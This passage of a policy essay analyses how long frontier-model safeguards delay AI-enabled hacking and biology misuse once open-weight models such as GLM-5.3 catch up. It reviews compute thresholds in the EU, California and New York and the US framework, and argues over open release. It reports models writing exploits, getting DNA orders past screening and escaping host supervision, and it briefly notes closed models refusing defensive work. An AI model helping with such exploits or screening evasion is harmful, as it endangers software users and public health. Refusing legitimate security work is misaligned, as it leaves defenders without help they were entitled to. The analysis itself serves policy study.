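The quiet first weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been working for 143 days and had found over 10,000 flaws. In April, those flaws would still have been in the software. CryptoSlate's article similarly argues that the order of discovery mattered for Firefox because Mozilla could fix problems before attackers searched for them on the same scale.

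Five or six weeks is also a short time to look for damage. Victims may not notice an intrusion for months, and attackers don't usually reveal which model they used. Donweb found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, but some may have gone unnoticed or not been linked to the model.

Lambert is more convincing when he argues that exploits like the one Epoch AI's researchers built for Firefox don't do harm by themselves. GPT-5.5 rivalled an early version of Mythos Preview on many tests, and its public release didn't cause a catastrophe, although the model had safeguards.

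Saxe opposes the restrictions from nearly the opposite starting point. He considers open-weight models the real emergency and wants the debate to move past keeping frontier models away from attackers. Uren agrees that criminals can't be stopped from getting dangerous models and would put the effort into hardening systems. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open models give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers can use.

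These arguments are strong against permanent restriction but weaker against a delay, which gives defenders time to harden their systems. Judging by the 2026 record, restricting Mythos Preview probably prevented some harm by giving the largest software makers access first, but nobody can yet estimate how much.

### When the small-model lag matters separately

An attacker who wants GLM-5.3's abilities doesn't have to wait for a version that fits on a gaming card, because online services rent out the full model. For many purposes, safeguards on frontier models therefore delay attackers only until an open-weight model of any size catches up.

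The further delay matters only if the companies that host models or rent out hardware use it to stop misuse. A service that runs the model for its customers can read their requests and close their accounts. A company that rents out bare hardware usually sees less of what its customers do, but it knows who is paying. In principle, these companies provide a second set of safeguards, which lasts until a model with the same ability can run on a machine the attacker owns.

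By December 5, 242 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, no published test had shown a model known to be small writing complete exploits for well-defended software. If no small model can, the second set of safeguards had already lasted 99 days longer than the first. But the second set did little in practice. No provider stopped Epoch AI's researchers when they attacked Firefox through rented copies of GLM-5.3, and a well-funded group could avoid supervision by buying eight data-centre chips.

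A small model matters most to people who can't afford such hardware and have strong reasons to avoid leaving records. One example is a lone person with questions about pathogens, who might need only a few dozen answers over several months. A gaming computer can easily provide those answers, and the questions could be one of the few early signs of what the person was planning. Another example is an attacker whose malware carries its own model and makes decisions inside a victim's network. The malware can't carry a 320-billion-parameter model, and calling an outside service would give defenders something to detect and block.

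### Why the same lag buys less in biology

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, millions of copies can be safe from it within days. The closest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine, and the fastest ever developed, against COVID-19, took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation by a Western regulator. Producing enough doses and giving them to people took much longer. The coalition that funds much of the world's epidemic-vaccine research now aims to develop vaccines in 100 days, which no one has yet done.

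The head start is also harder to use in biology than in hacking. Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in their own code and fix them. A model that is good at virology can't list future pathogens for vaccine makers to work through, and developers can't finish a specific vaccine before they know what it has to protect against. They can make general preparations, such as testing adaptable vaccine designs, reserving factory capacity and planning clinical trials, but most of these projects take years.

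Detection has the same problem. Public-health agencies can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater or hospital samples, but a useful network needs laboratories, trained staff and steady funding in many places. If an agency started from nothing on the day a frontier model gained a dangerous ability, it would have little of it running seven months later.

DNA-order screening is the biological defence most like software, because suppliers can update it quickly when someone finds a gap. They compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. In ABC-Bench, two open-weight models scored at least twice as high as human experts at getting an order past this kind of screening, so giving suppliers access to a stronger model that isn't publicly available could help them find gaps before attackers do. But an update protects only the suppliers that install it, and an attacker can order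 from any supplier that doesn't screen.

In the sum above, A should be much larger for biology than for hacking, because a hacker can use a new model the same day, while someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs skill, equipment and materials. Open-weight models also lag by at least seven months on the rarest specialist knowledge. The total time gained may therefore be longer in biology, even though it covers a smaller part of the work defenders need to do.

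The extra time can't be relied on for every user, because a trained biologist with a laboratory could have a much shorter A than the novices in the published trials. Nobody has measured A for such biologists. A brief safeguard failure is also more harmful in biology than in hacking, because a stolen password can be changed but people keep an answer that fills a gap in their knowledge.

### Why the newest abilities stay protected

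The end of protection for Mythos Preview's exploit writing didn't end protection for everything else. While Z.ai was catching up, the frontier moved on. At any date t, frontier-only safeguards cover the levels of ability that satisfy:

F(s) ≤ t < O(s)

F(s) is the date a frontier model first reached capability level s, and O(s) is the date an open-weight model first did. As long as open-weight models lag, there are always some levels that only frontier models have reached, although which levels these are keeps changing.

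The range of tasks that only frontier models can do depends on the pace of progress. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, frontier models can complete tasks 2^(6 ÷ 4.7), or about 2.4, times as long as models six months behind can. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same in months, safeguards on frontier models cover a wider range of tasks.

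Complete network attacks are now in that range. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better. GLM-5.3's average success rate can't have been above 23 percent, because it never completed the other ten attacks. Mythos Preview averaged 29 percent on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of such attacks. GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by August, but if the 13 scenarios come from CyScenarioBench, it still hadn't matched it at complete attacks in October. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened network in every run, is further ahead than Mythos Preview.

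Developers could adjust access as this range moves. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from mtslive's newsletter, suggests giving a model like Mythos 5 first to Glasswing's members, then to all security teams as key software becomes more secure, and finally to everyone with light safeguards. Each stage would begin when defenders had finished their work rather than on a fixed date. However, the time available for that work depends on how quickly Z.ai and its competitors catch up, which they could do before it is finished.

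This continuing protection is more valuable in hacking, because attackers and defenders compete. Defenders with a better model can find and fix vulnerabilities that attackers would exploit with an older one, and they get another chance with every new release. Biology may have a threshold instead. If an unguarded model can already help someone through the steps they couldn't manage alone, safeguards on a better model do little to stop them.

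## Laws and policies that cover only the largest models

The EU, California and New York wrote their AI safety rules for the largest models, which they identify mainly by the computation used in training. A model that runs on one graphics card falls below all of their thresholds unless its developer trains it for an unusually long time. The US government and the leading AI companies take the more direct approach of testing what each model can do, but the government's programme leaves out open models, and each company's policy covers only its own models.

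### The current thresholds

Regulators measure training computation in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models in this category must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the category because of its abilities or number of users. The law could therefore cover a small model, but only after someone had shown that it was dangerous.

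California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Every developer above it has to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

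| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | More than 10^26 operations | Advanced abilities that pose a national security risk |
| Fine-tuned models | Whoever retrains a model takes on duties if they add more than a third of the original computation | Further training counts towards the total | No published rule |
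| Distilled models | Computation spent on generating training text counts | No separate rule | No published rule |
| Open-weight models | Some exemptions, but none for models with systemic risk | Included | Excluded |

The EU's one-third rule comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Few people who adapt a small model would reach that threshold. Pei and colleagues gave their biology models 304 billion tokens of extra training, less than 1 percent of the 36 trillion Alibaba used to train the original Qwen3. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or plans to use, the required computation themselves, so a person who retrains a downloaded model would rarely qualify.

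Before it was amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That rule came from an earlier New York State Senate bill. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article and left distillation out of the definitions.

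The lost clause would have covered fewer distilled models than it seems. It applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a small company could have distilled a model without coming under the law. The teacher model also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's R1, the teacher of the 32-billion-parameter model that did well on GPQA Diamond, was built on a model that took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

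Neither of the two state laws has a general exemption for open-weight models. Both define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. But some duties make little sense once the weights are public, such as the requirement that large developers describe how they protect "unreleased model weights".

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its paperwork. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, finds the exemption's scope ambiguous. If open source includes publishing the training data, most open-weight models don't qualify, but if publishing the weights is enough, capable and risky models may escape scrutiny. The Act's wording is closer to the second reading, since it requires developers to publish the weights and information about the model's design and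 use, but not the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as posing systemic risk.

### How much computation a small model takes

A standard estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much again, which gives six operations in all. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like Alibaba's Qwen3 32B:

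6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24

This is about 70 percent of the EU threshold and 7 percent of the American one. The formula can also be used to calculate how much text a developer would need to reach each threshold. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
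|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 521 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

A small model could cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on about 50% more text. Small models can't reach the American threshold, and many large open-weight models probably can't either. For example, Z.ai reports training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.8 × 10^24 operations. That is almost the same as for Qwen3 32B, even though GLM-5 has 23 times as many parameters, because GLM-5 uses only a small fraction of them at a time.

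Those figures leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which all three laws count. Z.ai credits later training with all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 but hasn't said how much computation it took. Even so, a model like GLM-5.3 would fall under the state laws only if its total training computation were more than ten times that of GLM-5's main training. A model that can write exploits for Firefox may therefore have been trained with too little computation to count as a frontier model in California.

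### Why computation is becoming a weaker guide

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If an ability first appears at 10^26 operations, the time until a model trained with 7 × 10^24 can have it is:

8 × log₂(10^26 ÷ (7 × 10^24)) ≈ 31 months

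Epoch AI estimates that small models have caught up in general ability in 6 to 12 months, which is faster than this. Distillation probably helps, because the student benefits from computation used to train the teacher, which isn't counted in the student's total. The EU does count the computation used to generate training text, but this adds little. A teacher that uses 40 billion parameters per token needs about 8 × 10^22 operations to generate a trillion tokens, which would add around 1 percent to the total for Qwen3 32B.

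A training threshold also misses what users add later, such as the larger token budget that let GPT-5.3 Codex handle much longer hacking tasks without further training.

SB 53 may also miss specialised biological models, such as those trained on DNA sequences, because it covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many kinds of task. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10^23 operations instead of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

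Supporters of these laws usually reply that a law can be useful without covering every dangerous model. New general abilities appear first in the models that took the most computation, so rules for those models help governments see what smaller ones may be able to do later. In 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview could write exploits about four months before GLM-5.3 could. Computation is also a practical measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, while abilities only become clear afterwards. SB 53 requires the officials who review its definitions each year to consider how early developers can know whether they are covered and whether outsiders can check.

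This is a good argument for using computation to decide who has to test and report, but a weaker one for using it to decide which models are safe to publish. The California legislature acknowledged the difference in the law itself, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". But the yearly review is meant to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier, so it is more likely to raise the threshold than to extend the law to small models.

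### The White House framework

The US federal government selects models by tested ability rather than size. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

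A small model could qualify under the order if it hacked well enough, because nothing in the order depends on a model's size. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was good only at virology could not qualify.

The framework that officials showed to companies in August is narrower. It covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and includes a clause saying that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the time that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) includes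 the question of which models it covers.

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on how the companies are run, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Extending the framework might bring in American open-weight models such as Reflection's Beam, but probably not the strongest Chinese ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have less reason to seek. China has its own AI rules, but according to The Next Web, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster thinks they target political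 content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

Leading developers' own policies are also based on models' tested abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic test whether each new frontier model can help with biological weapons and other dangerous tasks, and add safeguards when it crosses a threshold. Such a policy could apply to a model of any size, but only if the model's developer has one, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

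Some policies let a company relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model without them. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could do this only if it rigorously confirmed the rival's release, judged that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed a similar step if another company's actions already posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and argue for government regulation. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 rules may no longer apply.

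The reasoning is that a safeguard on one model prevents little if attackers can use an equally good model without it. Open-weight releases routinely create this situation. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, a company could have argued that blocking exploit writing at Mythos Preview's level no longer did much good.

Such an argument deserves caution for three reasons. GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but apparently not at carrying out whole attacks, so a company would have to compare each ability separately. A closed service is also easier to use than a model that needs several data-centre chips, and many attackers still use closed models. Finally, OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet when the rival has published its weights, because people can run those weights without a filter, and almost any filter would be more protective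 than that.

SB 53 gives these clauses some legal weight because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that used a clause already in its framework might argue that it had not changed the framework, so the conditions in the clause matter more than the reporting rule.

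### What governments and developers could do

Testing a model before its weights are public is the most direct remedy. Outsiders did this with Kimi K3, at least for hacking. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The British and American testing institutes published their assessment on July 23. However, neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights, and the remaining four days would have left little time to act on a worse result.

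Thorough tests are expensive because testers also have to try versions of the model with refusals removed and further training added. If every small model needed a check like the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss, many universities and small companies would have to stop publishing models. A less expensive rule could start with a short question test and require further testing only for models that match experts. But Meta's 32-billion-parameter CWM had already reached the expert score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so many small models might still need the thorough tests.

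De Gregorio would control specific high-risk abilities, such as reliable exploit writing, instead of whole models. He suggests adjusting computation thresholds based on test results, so that they don't cover harmless models or miss efficient dangerous ones. He also suggests publishing a model's main weights while restricting access to its most sensitive parts, though he admits this is technically difficult. Filtering the training data is a simpler way to keep dangerous biology out of a published model, but someone can add it back by retraining the model.

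Delaying publication, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, gives defenders some time. It also keeps the model from researchers and security teams outside the developer's programme, and a smaller company may lose customers while it waits.

Companies that host models could check who their customers are and watch for attacks, but the state laws don't currently require this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only hosts or builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer in New York. If checks were required, customers would lose some privacy, and hosts would sometimes block legitimate security work. Some attackers would also switch to their own hardware, and the checks could do nothing about a model small enough to run at home.

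Trade restrictions have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Rented data-centre hardware is a plausible chokepoint for large models, but a gaming card at home isn't. As of mid-October, the US government hadn't banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans, measures against distillation and support for American competitors. A procurement ban can keep a model out of government offices, but it doesn't stop criminals from downloading it.

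Defences that work equally well against small and large models avoid this problem. The June executive order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate fixes. It also told the government's cybersecurity agency to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The equivalents in biology are screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks. These measures are slow, however, and much of the cost falls on organisations that had no part in building the models.

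### The case for open release

A rule against publishing weights would take away some benefits of openness. Researchers and small companies can build on a good open model without paying to train one, and outsiders can examine it. People with confidential files or source code can also use a small model without sending anything to another company, which is as useful to hospitals and security teams as it is to criminals.

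Open weights are also harder to take away. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and they recommend open-weight models as one of several ways for smaller countries to protect themselves. They also warn that this protection is more vulnerable to politics than people commonly assume.

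The strongest practical example of an open model helping with defense is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to protect itself after closed models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a 750-billion-parameter model in an emergency, so its experience is better evidence about security companies than about hospitals. A small model would be easier for a hospital to run, but the hospital would still need staff to install the fixes.
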